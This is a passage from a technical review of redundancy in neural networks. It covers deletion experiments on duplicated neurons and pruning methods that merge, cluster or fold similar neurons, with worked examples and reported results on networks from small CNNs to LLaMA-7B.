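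Functional redundancy can also occur without semantic redundancy. In the doubled layers that Casper and colleagues constructed, neurons that computed something entirely new could be removed without effect because the rest of the network did not use their output. Finding out whether a neuron matters therefore requires changing the network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the same point about Network Dissection and calls for deletion experiments, because the method's labels do not establish that a neuron plays the role of its concept in the network's decisions.

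### Why deleting one neuron can mislead

Suppose ten copies of a neuron encode a concept, and each adds 0.5 points to the score of the correct label, which leads its only rival by 3.2 points. Deleting one copy reduces the lead to 2.7, so the prediction stays the same, but deleting all ten puts the rival ahead. Deleting neurons one at a time and counting changed labels would therefore make all ten seem unimportant.

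| Copies deleted | Lead of the correct label | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 7 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 10 | −1.8 | 14% |

The probabilities come from the usual formula for two labels, 1/(1 + e^(−lead)). Measuring probabilities instead of labels helps only a little. A single deletion lowers the probability by about 2.4 percentage points, so the drops from ten separate tests add up to 24 points, whereas deleting the whole group lowers it by 82. The score is a better measure here, because ten losses of 0.5 add up to 5. But in a deep network, later layers apply non-linear functions, so even the effects on the score need not add up.

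Xuanyuan and colleagues encountered this problem in graph networks and rejected single-neuron deletion as a measure of importance because of the many redundant neurons. They instead measured how much a neuron's contributions vary between the possible classes. If neuron k has activation nₖ and outgoing weights wₖ¹ to wₖʳ to the r classes, its importance is

Var(wₖ¹nₖ, …, wₖʳnₖ)

averaged over the data. This measure also underrates copies. If one neuron splits into ten equal ones, each contribution shrinks to a tenth, so its variance shrinks to a hundredth. The ten scores together add up to only a tenth of the original. A low score for each neuron is therefore no reason to delete all of them.

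### Removing groups of neurons

Removing a whole group of neurons prevents copies within it from compensating for one another, but any large deletion can damage a network, so the damage is hard to interpret without a comparison. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

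The researchers formed the groups by spectral clustering, which divides a network into sets of neurons with strong links inside each set and weak links between sets. They measured link strength in one version by the absolute weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers, and in the other by the squared rank correlation of their activations. They then split each cluster by layer, deleted one part at a time and measured the fall in accuracy.

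The table gives results for clusters formed from the whole network. The first measure summarises how often a cluster did more damage than the random groups, with 0.98 expected by chance. The second approximates the damage from a typical cluster as a multiple of the average from random groups.

| Network and data | Links based on | Unusually damaging clusters (0.98 by chance) | Typical damage relative to random groups |
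|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.89 | 1.3 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 1.40 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activations | 1.30 | 1.0 |

Removing a cluster caused severe damage more often than chance would predict, even where removing the typical cluster did no more harm than removing a random group of neurons. Redundant copies of a concept could explain this. Suppose a layer has ten concepts, each encoded by ten duplicate neurons. Deleting all the copies of one concept removes it completely, while deleting ten random neurons removes about a tenth of the copies of each concept and may change nothing. But a cluster could also be unusually important because its neurons perform different steps of one computation.

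Hod and colleagues gave two reasons why duplicates were not the whole explanation. First, activation-based clusters were not consistently more important than weight-based ones. Clustering by activations should find duplicates more readily, because the weights used link neurons in different layers. Second, they trained VGG networks without dropout or weight decay, expecting fewer duplicates, and the clusters were often at least as important relative to random groups.

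The second argument is weaker than the first. It depends on dropout and weight decay increasing duplication, but the measurements on dropout conflict, and Casper and colleagues found that both had only modest effects on redundancy. Two of the study's tables also give almost the same figures for the networks without regularisation, even though they report different measurements, so at least one table probably contains a copying error. Measuring the similarity of neurons within each cluster would have been a more direct check.

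Hod and colleagues also generated images that activated a whole cluster as strongly as possible. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, such images activated the correlation-based clusters about twice as strongly as they activated random groups. The neurons in these clusters therefore responded to compatible features. But the clusters were not specialised for particular labels, and deleting one usually affected the classes more evenly than deleting a random group.

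### Removing the neurons for a concept

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, selected neurons for each concept in GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They averaged the model's final hidden states over 2,000 sentences about a concept and fed this average back into the model as if it were a word. They then switched off one feed-forward neuron at a time and measured how much the probabilities of words related to the concept changed. They took the neurons with the largest effects as the concept neurons.

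In one experiment, the model had to complete short biographies with words for the right gender. The researchers removed neurons associated with male or female stereotypes:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on men, after removing male neurons | Accuracy on women, after removing female neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 4.3% |
| 11 | 5.0% | 2.9% |

One neuron had a large effect on these answers, so the concept's effect was not shared equally among many copies. But the method selects neurons for their individual effects, so it would miss a concept held by ten copies with small effects each. The experiment therefore doesn't show that groups of copies are rare.

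A model's answers can also change while it still encodes the concept. Removing 11 male neurons raised accuracy on women to 99.2%, so the model chose female words almost every time. Suppose male words lead by 2 points in biographies of men and trail by 2 in biographies of women. Removing a neuron that always adds 3 points to male words changes these leads to −1 and −5. Every answer is now female, but the two kinds of biography still differ by 4 points.

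Kavuri and colleagues also removed whole clusters of neurons. They formed the clusters with k-means, using each neuron's activation on the single concept vector, so neurons in a cluster had similar activations on one input but not necessarily similar meanings. Accuracy fell as k grew, from 88% on men and 52% on women for the top cluster at k = 2 to 17% and 10% at k = 100. It is unclear how many neurons each test removed, because the study first defines k as the number of clusters but later treats it as the number of neurons.

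The lowest scores are hard to explain as a loss of information. Every answer in the test is one of two genders, so a model with no information about gender would average 50%. At k = 100 the average was 13%, so reversing every answer would give 87%. Either the model still contained information about gender or something went wrong in the evaluation. Comparing with random groups, as in Hod and colleagues' experiments, would have shown how much of the damage was specific to the concept.

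The same caution applies to the hate speech experiment. After Kavuri and colleagues switched off ten neurons, GPT-2 gave the correct last word of hateful sentences an average probability of about 0.000005, which is lower than the 0.00002 expected from guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens. Such a large drop could mean that switching off the neurons damaged the model in general, and the test included no neutral sentences that could rule this out.

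Removing all the neurons with a concept's label can also fail to remove the concept. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found neurons that responded to rulers, plasters and reddish skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. They deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, but the network remained highly sensitive to these features. Adding a red tint to images still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma cases by more than 20%. Retraining on images with artificially added rulers, plasters and red tints worked much better.

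Because a VGG network passes all its information through each layer in turn, the red tint must have affected the output through the 472 remaining neurons. Some of these may also have detected red skin but been missed by the labelling. Others may have detected something else, such as the colour of a mole, and responded to the tint incidentally. In that case, the network had no spare copy of the concept, but the tint could still change the output through neurons that detected other things.

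### Compensation without duplication

A network can also keep working after a deletion because later components change the signals they send and restore some of the lost effect. In language models, researchers call this self-repair. In the duplication example with ten copies, by contrast, the other nine send exactly the same signals as before, and their combined effect is large enough to keep the prediction unchanged.

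Normalisation alone can partly compensate for a removed neuron. Many transformers rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before computing the output. Suppose the hidden state is (6, 8), with length 10, and its first coordinate supports the correct word. After rescaling to length 1, this coordinate is 0.6. Removing a neuron that contributed 2 to it changes the hidden state to (4, 8), whose length is about 8.9, so the rescaled coordinate is 0.45. Dividing by the original length of 10 would have given 0.4. Rescaling therefore makes up almost a quarter of the loss, although no neuron duplicates the removed one.

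A later neuron can also act as a backup. Suppose that neuron A has activation 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A later neuron, B, receives separate evidence for the concept, e, which has the same values, and computes

B = ReLU(e − A)

Both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1. While A works, B is always zero. If A is removed, B takes the value of e and the output stays correct. The network has the information in two places, but B is not a copy of A. Their activations are uncorrelated in the intact network because B's activation never varies.

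Treating the two neurons as copies would cause errors. B looks unnecessary because deleting it changes nothing while A is present, but without B the network can no longer compensate for the loss of A. Merging the neurons by deleting A and adding its outgoing weight to B's would count B's output twice, giving 2 instead of 1.

Work on factual recall uses the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for different neurons, or sets of neurons, that can each support the same fact. The model can still recall the fact when one set is suppressed, but not when all of them are. In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts can perform the same function, so they need not be copies. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, one set might respond to the word "capital" and another to a mention of the French government. Both would support the same answer in some sentences, but neither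 could always replace the other.

Deletion alone can't distinguish these cases, because in each one removing one part does little and removing several does a lot. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" follow this pattern. Holding later activations at their original values after the deletion tests for self-repair. If the damage grows, those later parts had been compensating. If it does not, the remaining neurons already had enough effect, and comparing their activations with those of the deleted neuron shows whether they were copies.

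### Pruning similar neurons to uncover structure

If several neurons share a concept, removing the surplus might make a network's internal organisation easier to recognise. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, using small networks that each draw one image. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so each neuron's activations across the pixels also form an image. A network has compositional structure if it builds the image from reusable parts with stable meanings.

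The images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that generated the pictures, and these networks often had compositional structure. Networks trained by gradient descent could reproduce the same images almost exactly, but their internal features were usually fragmented and overlapping.

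The pruning method repeats a short cycle:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the pictures formed by every pair of neurons in a layer.
2. Match each neuron with its most similar neighbour and keep the pairs above a threshold.
3. Delete one neuron at random from each pair, unless the cycle has already deleted one of them.
4. Retrain the remaining network.

In one network, deleting neurons and retraining reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 (94%). The remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more consistent left–right symmetry. This does not show that the deleted neurons were copies of their partners. The method retrains the network instead of adding each deleted neuron's outgoing weights to its partner's, and retraining can also compensate for the loss of neurons that contributed something different.

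Do and colleagues scored compositional structure by changing one non-zero weight at a time and checking with a vision-language model whether the image still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that passed this test. Pruning similar neurons gave scores above zero on all three images, while three other pruning methods scored zero on all of them at the same number of weights. The scores for pruning similar neurons rose with a better training algorithm, though in one setting only 5% of the weights for the skull passed.

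The comparison supports the idea that the choice of connections matters, not just their number. But the score is an indirect measure of structure, because redundancy can also make a network tolerate changes. If ten copies of a neuron contribute equally, altering a weight in one of them barely changes the image. Comparing networks with the same number of weights only partly solves this problem. Deleting randomly chosen neurons in the same cycle would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing neurons by similarity and how much from gradual pruning and retraining.

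Removing similar neurons was also not enough on its own. The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each image and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks. When one network had to draw three images, the same pruning did not produce neurons with clear individual meanings. The experiments did not include convolutional networks or transformers.

Do and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why wide networks seldom have compositional structure. For a network with L layers of W neurons and a task with P parts, they bound the share of low-error solutions that are compositional by

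W(W − 1)…(W − P + 1) / W^(P(L − 1))

With two parts and three layers, the bound is 0.9% for 10 neurons per layer and 0.01% for 100. The formula does not support their claim that the bound shrinks towards zero for any network with at least two layers. With two layers, it rises from 90% to 99% over the same widths, so it does not limit such networks. Even in deeper networks, the bound concerns how common compositional solutions are among all solutions that fit, and training does not choose among these at random.

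## Early methods that prune by merging similar neurons

Do and colleagues pruned similar neurons to make a network's structure easier to see, but most researchers who prune this way want a smaller, faster network. Methods for doing this date back to the late 1980s. Successful pruning is evidence of similar neurons only if it worked because the neurons were similar. The network might have worked without the deleted neurons anyway, or further training might have repaired the damage.

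### Merging units with matching outputs

Sietsma and Dow (1988), in *Neural Net Pruning*, proposed training a network that is larger than necessary and pruning it afterwards, because a network that is too small cannot learn its task and one that is too large runs slowly.

Their method, which they also described in 1991, relied on the designer's judgement. The hidden neurons were threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. The designer ran all the training examples through the trained network and looked for three patterns:

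- If a unit has the same output on every example, the designer removes it and adjusts the thresholds in the next layer.
- If two units have identical outputs, the designer keeps one and gives it the sum of their outgoing weights.
- If two units have opposite outputs, they can also merge. When B is on exactly when A is off, B's output is 1 minus A's, so one can subtract B's outgoing weight from A's and add it to the next unit's bias.

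This procedure compares activations, not weights, so units that it merges might disagree on new inputs.

A further stage removed units that matched no other unit but were not needed to tell the training examples apart. Suppose three units encode four examples as 000, 011, 101 and 110. The first two digits already distinguish all four, so this stage could remove the third unit. That unit computes the XOR of the other two, which a single threshold unit in the next layer cannot do. If the network needs the XOR, removing the third unit means adding another hidden layer, which the method allowed. Pruning therefore tended to turn short, wide networks into longer, narrower ones.

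On a demonstration problem, the method found fairly small networks that generalised well, although networks of that size could not learn the problem reliably from random weights. Brutzkus and Globerson's analysis of XOR suggests that extra neurons help because they make it more likely that some start near each direction the task requires. Training on noisy inputs left fewer units to remove, perhaps because units with similar outputs on clean inputs can differ when noise is added.

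Other early methods reduced the number of units during training. Burkitt (1991), in *Optimization of the Architecture of Feed-forward Neural Networks with Hidden Layers*, added temporary units and an extra loss term that caused redundant hidden units to fuse. Kruschke made neurons compete if their incoming weight vectors were nearly parallel or opposite, which drove some of the vectors' lengths to zero. Both methods change what the network learns, so the number of neurons they eliminate does not measure how many duplicate neurons ordinary training produces.

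Some researchers added redundancy on purpose. Izui and Pentland (1990), in *Analysis of Neural Networks with Redundancy*, studied networks with duplicated units. Later experiments by Medler and Dawson, in *Using Redundancy to Improve the Performance of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggested an optimal level of redundancy.

### A rule for choosing which neurons to merge

Comparing incoming weights instead of activations makes it possible to merge neurons without any data. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a rule for choosing the pair. Let neuron j have incoming weights wⱼ, including its bias, and outgoing weight aⱼ. If one deletes neuron j and adds aⱼ to neuron i's outgoing weight, the output on input x changes by

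aⱼ [σ(wᵢ·x) − σ(wⱼ·x)]

For activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1, the difference between the activations is at most the difference between the weighted sums. That difference is (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x in size, and the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Therefore

(change in output)² ≤ aⱼ² ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² ‖x‖²

The average of ‖x‖² over the data is the same for every pair of neurons in the layer, so it does not affect which pair has the lowest bound. What remains is the cost of deleting j in favour of i:

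sᵢⱼ = aⱼ² ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

If the next layer has several neurons, aⱼ² becomes the average of j's squared outgoing weights. The procedure computes the cost for every pair in both directions. For the pair with the lowest cost, it deletes neuron j and adds j's outgoing weights to neuron i's. It then updates the costs and repeats.

For example, a layer has three ReLU neurons without biases. A has incoming weights (2, 1) and outgoing weight 3, B has (2, 2) and 1, and C has (0, 1) and 0.4. The costs are as follows:

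| Neuron deleted | In favour of A | In favour of B | In favour of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 36 |
| B | 1 | – | 5 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.8 | – |

The lowest score is 0.64, so C is merged into A first, which raises A's outgoing weight to 3.4. Merging B into A still has a score of 1, while merging A into B now has a score of 3.4² = 11.56. B is therefore merged into A next, and A ends with an outgoing weight of 4.4. On the input (1, 1), the original layer contributes 13.4 to the output and the remaining neuron contributes 13.2. If B and C were deleted without changing A's outgoing weight, the contribution would be only 9.

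C was removed first because its outgoing weight is small, even though its incoming weights are the farthest from the others'. A small bound therefore does not prove that a neuron has a near-copy. By the same kind of bound, deleting C is better than merging it. Deleting a ReLU neuron is like replacing it with one whose incoming weights are all zero, which for C gives a bound of only 0.4² × 1 = 0.16.

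The basic rule also fails to match neurons that differ only in scale. Srinivas and Babu therefore rescale the incoming weight vectors of ReLU neurons to length 1 and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. In practice they rescale only the weights, not the biases, and measure the relative difference between weights and between biases. This worked much better in their experiments, but it no longer follows directly from the bound. Their formula divides the difference between two biases by the size of their sum, so tiny biases with opposite signs can make otherwise identical neurons look very different.

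### How much the rule removed

Srinivas and Babu tested the rule on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They pruned only its fully connected hidden layer of 500 neurons, which held 99% of the weights, and did not retrain the network. Its original accuracy was 99.06%. The table compares merging with two kinds of deletion:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after deleting neurons with small weights | Accuracy after random deletion |
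|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.09% | 99.05% | 98.63% |
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

Removing 420 neurons eliminated 83.5% of the network's parameters and reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The headline figure of up to 85% is based on this result. But deleting 420 neurons at random still left an accuracy of 91%, so much of the possible pruning did not depend on finding similar neurons.

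They used the merger costs to decide when to stop merging. The cost of each merger stayed low for most of the process, then rose steeply at about the point where test error also began to rise. A cutoff based only on the distribution of costs led to the removal of 440 neurons, which left an accuracy of 97.99%. This cutoff worked less well when the original network was less accurate.

CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, tolerated much less pruning. Removing 1,400 neurons from one fully connected layer and 713 from the next eliminated 35% of the network's weights and lowered accuracy from 57.84% to 55.6%. Removing 700 neurons from the earlier layer alone eliminated 15% of the weights and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. For CaffeNet, the researchers tried several fractions of the suggested cutoff and used validation data to choose among the results, so only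 the merging was data-free.

In a smaller test, they pruned a network with 20 sigmoid neurons that classified emails as spam or not. The method failed completely when they deleted neurons without adding their outgoing weights to those of other neurons. This shows that compensation matters, but not that the merged neurons were copies. Suppose two unrelated sigmoid neurons each have an average activation of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. Deleting one lowers the next neuron's average input by 1, and adding its outgoing weight to the other's restores the average.

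Merging neurons chosen at random, with the same compensation, would show how much of the benefit comes from similarity.

### Choosing a diverse subset

*Diversity Networks* (Mariet and Sra, 2015) introduced DivNet, a method that looks for a set of neurons with different activations and uses them to reconstruct the rest.

To choose which neurons to keep, DivNet computes a similarity between every pair from the distance between their activations on the training data. It then draws a random subset from a determinantal point process, which makes subsets of dissimilar neurons more likely. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two neurons with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If s is 0.99, the determinant is about 0.02, and if s is 0.1, it is 0.99, so the process is about 50 times as likely to choose the dissimilar pair.

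DivNet then approximates each removed neuron's activations by a weighted sum of the kept neurons' activations, using least squares. Suppose this gives

v₃ ≈ 0.5v₁ + 2v₂

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the activations of three neurons. If the third neuron has an outgoing weight of 4, DivNet removes it and adds 2 to the first neuron's outgoing weight and 8 to the second's. The removed neuron need not resemble either of the others, so the method exploits linear redundancy and not just copies.

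The researchers trained fully connected sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on MNIST and with three layers of 1,000 on CIFAR-10. They reweighted the pruned networks but did not retrain them. Test error changed as follows:

| Share of hidden neurons kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 51% |
| 75% | 7% | 52% |
| 50% | 17% | 54% |
| 25% | 29% | 62% |

Removing half of the neurons barely harmed DivNet's CIFAR-10 networks, but these were already poor classifiers. On MNIST, it raised the error from 3% to 17%, whereas Srinivas and Babu removed 84% of one layer and raised the error by less than one percentage point. Unlike theirs, DivNet's networks had no convolutional layers and lost neurons from both hidden layers, so the errors from pruning one layer could affect the next. Even on the same data set, the number of surplus neurons depends heavily on the network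 and on which layers one prunes.

DivNet performed better than random selection followed by the same reweighting, especially in the last hidden layer. But reweighting also greatly improved the randomly pruned networks, so much of the benefit came from reconstructing the missing activations rather than from choosing which neurons to keep. Doimo and colleagues similarly found that random subsets of a wide layer can reproduce the whole layer.

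### Merging by direction

In *Neuron Merging* (2020), Kim, Kim and colleagues returned to comparing weights and extended merging to convolutional layers. Their method chooses which neurons to keep by an ordinary pruning criterion, such as the size of the incoming weights. It then matches each removed neuron to the kept neuron whose incoming weights have the highest cosine similarity to its own. It multiplies the removed neuron's outgoing weights by the ratio of the two incoming weight vectors' lengths and adds the result to the kept neuron's outgoing weights.

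Kim and colleagues proved that, with ReLU, moving the scaling into the next layer is exact for all inputs only if each removed neuron is a positive multiple of a single kept neuron. Using a combination of several kept neurons is generally not exact. DivNet can still use combinations because it fits them to the activations on a particular data set.

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each filter's output separately, so two filters with identical weights can have different outputs. The method therefore pairs filters based on both the angle between them and the difference that this shift would leave between their outputs.

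In the main test, the researchers took a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and removed half of the filters in the first convolutional layer and the last six, which eliminated 64% of the network's parameters. Without any retraining, accuracy fell from 93.70% to 88.70% after deletion alone, but only to 93.16% after merging. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they pruned only four layers and eliminated 44% of the parameters, but merging still lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. They suggest that networks have less filter redundancy when they must distinguish more classes.

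Merging also helped more when the network was wider. With half of the filters in its inner layers removed, WideResNet-40-4 lost less than 5% of its accuracy after merging. The narrower ResNet-56 was more than 30 points more accurate after merging than after deletion, but remained well below its original accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow network having too few similar filters to replace those removed.

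These results are better evidence of similarity than deletion alone, but they do not show that the merged filters were near-copies. In convolutional networks, the method merged a filter if its similarity to the chosen partner was at least 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84°. Two filters at this threshold share only 1% of their squared length. The actual similarities may have been much higher, since Ayinde and colleagues found many fairly similar filters in a VGG-16. A list of the merged pairs' similarities would show how close they were.

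### Clustering and retraining

*CUP* (Duggal, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses clustering to decide how many filters each layer should keep. It describes each filter by a list of numbers that includes the overall size of its weights for each input channel, its bias and the sizes of its outgoing weights. Hierarchical clustering then repeatedly merges the two groups of filters whose merger least increases the variation within groups. *CUP* cuts the resulting trees for all layers at the same height, so layers with many similar filters lose more of them.

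The method can cluster filters that are not copies. For example, it gives a horizontal-edge filter and a vertical-edge filter identical incoming features if they have the same total weight in every channel. It can also separate exact copies because it compares outgoing weights too, even though copies can be merged when those weights differ.

CUP keeps the filter with the largest features in each cluster, deletes the rest rather than merging them, and retrains the network. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this reduced the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 2.47 and lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by 0.81 points.

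This result shows that a smaller network can do nearly the same work, but it is only weak evidence of how the original network did it. Suppose a network recognises dogs partly by their ears and partly by their tails. If someone deletes the neurons for tails, further training could restore the accuracy by making the neurons for ears more precise. The accuracy would then recover even though the two groups of neurons were never copies and neither could have replaced the other without new weights.

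Kim and colleagues provide direct evidence that retraining hides the advantage of merging neurons over deleting them. In their ResNet-56, merging preserved much more accuracy than deletion before retraining, but the two versions reached similar accuracy afterwards. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a method has found redundant neurons, even if the method selects neurons by their similarity.

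Duggal and colleagues also introduced a "retrain-free" version of CUP. It prunes the network at the start of each pass through the training data and raises the height of the cut during training. On ResNet-50, it reduced the number of operations by a factor of 2.20 and lowered top-1 accuracy (which counts only the network's best guess) by 1.47 points.

The name means there is no separate round of training at the end. The remaining filters keep learning after each deletion, so they can compensate for what the network has lost. But early pruning may remove filters that would have become different later. In the network that RoyChowdhury and colleagues followed through training, for instance, large groups of similar neurons formed early and then partly broke up.

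### Rounding weights before merging

RED, the method of Yvinec and colleagues, rounds a network's weights before looking for duplicate neurons, and does not retrain the network. For each layer, it estimates the density of the weight values, then replaces every weight between two adjacent low points in the density with the value at the peak between them.

Filters can become identical even when their weights are not very small. Suppose a layer's weights have peaks at 0 and 0.5, with a low point at 0.25. The filters (0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, −0.2) are about 50° apart, but both round to (0.5, 0), so RED would merge them as exact copies.

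The method can also merge filters that are merely close to each other by averaging their weights. Yvinec and colleagues tested both kinds of merging with and without rounding on networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the approximate version, they merged as many filters as possible without reducing accuracy. The table gives the share of parameters removed:

| Network | Exact merging, no rounding | Approximate merging, no rounding | Exact merging after rounding | Approximate merging after rounding |
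|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 19% | 25% | 41% |
| ResNet-56 | 0% | 61% | 58% | 78% |
| ResNet-164 | 0% | 79% | 63% | 89% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0% | 47% | 26% | 59% |

Rounding created all the exact copies but only part of the redundancy that RED removed. In ResNet-56, approximate merging removed 61% of the parameters without rounding and 78% with it. In ResNet-20, rounding more than doubled the reduction in parameters.

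The results without rounding are more informative about the original networks, but they are still not counts of near-copies, because the approximate method sets no fixed limit on how different merged filters can be. It merges the closest filters first and continues until accuracy falls, so it may also merge dissimilar filters that the network does not need. Finding the stopping point requires labelled data, although merging does not.

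The share of parameters removed also overstates the share of filters removed, because deleting a filter removes both its own weights and the next layer's weights on its output. If every layer loses half of its filters, only about a quarter of the weights between layers remain. Similarly, removing 61% of the parameters requires removing only about 38% of the filters if every layer loses the same share.

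RED's main result on ImageNet is even harder to interpret as a measure of duplication. RED removed 39.6% of the parameters of a ResNet-50 while lowering accuracy from 76.2% to 76.1%, but the 39.6% includes savings from a final step that splits convolutions into simpler operations so that several filters can share the same spatial patterns. Filters that share a pattern for one input channel can differ in every other channel, so this step saves parameters even where no two filters are copies.

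## Clustering whole layers: model folding compared with deletion

Model folding sorts all the neurons of a layer into clusters at once and replaces each cluster with its average, whereas Srinivas and Babu, and later Kim and colleagues, paired each removed neuron with one that stayed. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) introduced folding in *Forget the Data and Fine-tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress* as a way to shrink a network without retraining it or using any training data.

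### Clustering and averaging

Let W be the matrix of a layer's incoming weights, with one row per neuron. Folding sorts the rows into k clusters and approximates W by

W ≈ UM

Each row of M is the average weight vector of one cluster. Each row of U corresponds to one neuron and has a 1 in the column of that neuron's cluster and zeros elsewhere. The product UM therefore gives every neuron the average weights of its cluster.

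For fixed clusters, the averages are the choice of M that minimises the squared difference between W and UM. In symbols, M = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀW, where Uᵀ adds up the rows in each cluster and (UᵀU)⁻¹ divides each sum by the size of the cluster. Putting this into UM gives

W ≈ CW, with C = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

The matrix C is a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

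For example, suppose three neurons have incoming weights (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8) and (−1, 0), and the first two form a cluster. The rows of U are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rows of M are (1.1, 1.9) and (−1, 0). The rows of C are (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With their incoming weights both replaced by the mean (1.1, 1.9), the first two neurons have identical activations, so one can be removed if its outgoing weights are added to the other's.

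Wang and colleagues cluster neurons with k-means, using each neuron's incoming weights joined to its outgoing weights (its column in the next layer's matrix). As with CUP, including the outgoing weights can separate neurons with identical incoming weights, but it helps when the incoming weights differ. Suppose two active ReLU neurons share one input x and have incoming weights 1 and 3. If both have outgoing weight 2, they contribute 2x + 6x = 8x. The merged neuron, with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 4, also contributes 8x, because the errors from averaging the incoming weights cancel when the outgoing weights are equal. If the outgoing weights are instead 1 and 3, the pair contributes x + 9x = 10x, but the merged neuron still contributes 8x.

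For networks with batch normalisation, one version of folding first divides each filter's weights by the standard deviation of its output. Filters that differ only in scale then have the same incoming weights.

### Variance collapse and its repair

Averaging neurons that are not perfectly correlated shrinks their activations. If N neurons each have variance 1 and their mean correlation is r, the variance of their average is

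[N + (N² − N) r] / N²

For four neurons with a mean correlation of 0.5, this is (4 + 12 × 0.5)/16 = 0.625. It would be 1 for perfectly correlated neurons and 0.25 for uncorrelated ones. The loss can build up, because each layer receives the shrunken output of the one before. If ten successive layers each multiplied the variance by 0.625, less than 1% of the original variance would be left. Researchers call this variance collapse.

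The repair multiplies the averaged neuron by

N / √(N + (N² − N) r)

In the example the factor is 4/√10, or about 1.26. This multiplies the variance by 1.6, and 1.6 × 0.625 = 1.

The repair restores the size of the activations but not the information that averaging removed. If every pair among the four neurons has a correlation of 0.5, their average has a correlation of 0.79 with each of them, and rescaling doesn't change that. So the merged neuron accounts for only 62.5% of each original neuron's variance.

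Computing r exactly requires data. The version of Wang and colleagues' method that needs the least computation assumes that the layer's inputs are uncorrelated, and so estimates r as the mean cosine similarity of the weight vectors. This estimate can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of two neurons with perpendicular weights and weighted sums that correlate at 0.98, the average has a variance of 0.99 and needs almost no repair, but a repair based on the estimate r = 0 doubles the variance to 1.98.

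A slower version generates its own images by adjusting random noise until the network assigns the images to chosen classes and the activations match the averages and variances that batch normalisation stored during training. Passing these images through the folded network once is enough to correct its statistics. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this worked about as well as using real images.

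### Results on ResNet-18 and LLaMA-7B

After folding removed 70% of its weights (about 45% of its filters), the ResNet-18 still classified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Deleting the filters with the smallest weights instead left it barely better than chance. On ImageNet, accuracy fell much more steeply under every method.

Wang and colleagues also found that deleting filters worked better than folding them in networks trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero. Many filters in such a network contribute almost nothing, and deletion removes them without disturbing the rest. Wider networks folded better than narrower ones. In a VGG-11, the correlations between matched filters also rose with width, which agrees with the earlier evidence that wider layers hold more similar neurons.

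Folding worked much less well on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model has no batch normalisation, so Wang and colleagues folded it without repair. They compared folding with deletion by weight size and with methods that use sample text to decide what to remove. Each method removed 20% of the model. The accuracies are averages over four tests of reading and reasoning.

| Method | Uses sample text | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
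|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.68 | 65.6% |
| Deletion by weight size | no | 36,136 | 35.4% |
| Folding | no | 13.33 | 50.2% |
| ShortGPT | yes | 15.48 | 55.1% |
| LLM-Pruner | yes | 10.53 | 54.3% |
| SliceGPT | yes | 7.00 | 56.1% |
| FLAP | yes | 6.87 | 61.8% |
| Wanda | yes | 8.22 | 63.0% |

Wang and colleagues call folding's performance comparable to that of methods that use data, but this seems generous. Guessing would give an average of about 37.5%, so folding lost more than half of the model's advantage over chance. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the folded model scored 62.3%, about the same as the 62.2% it would get by always answering "yes".

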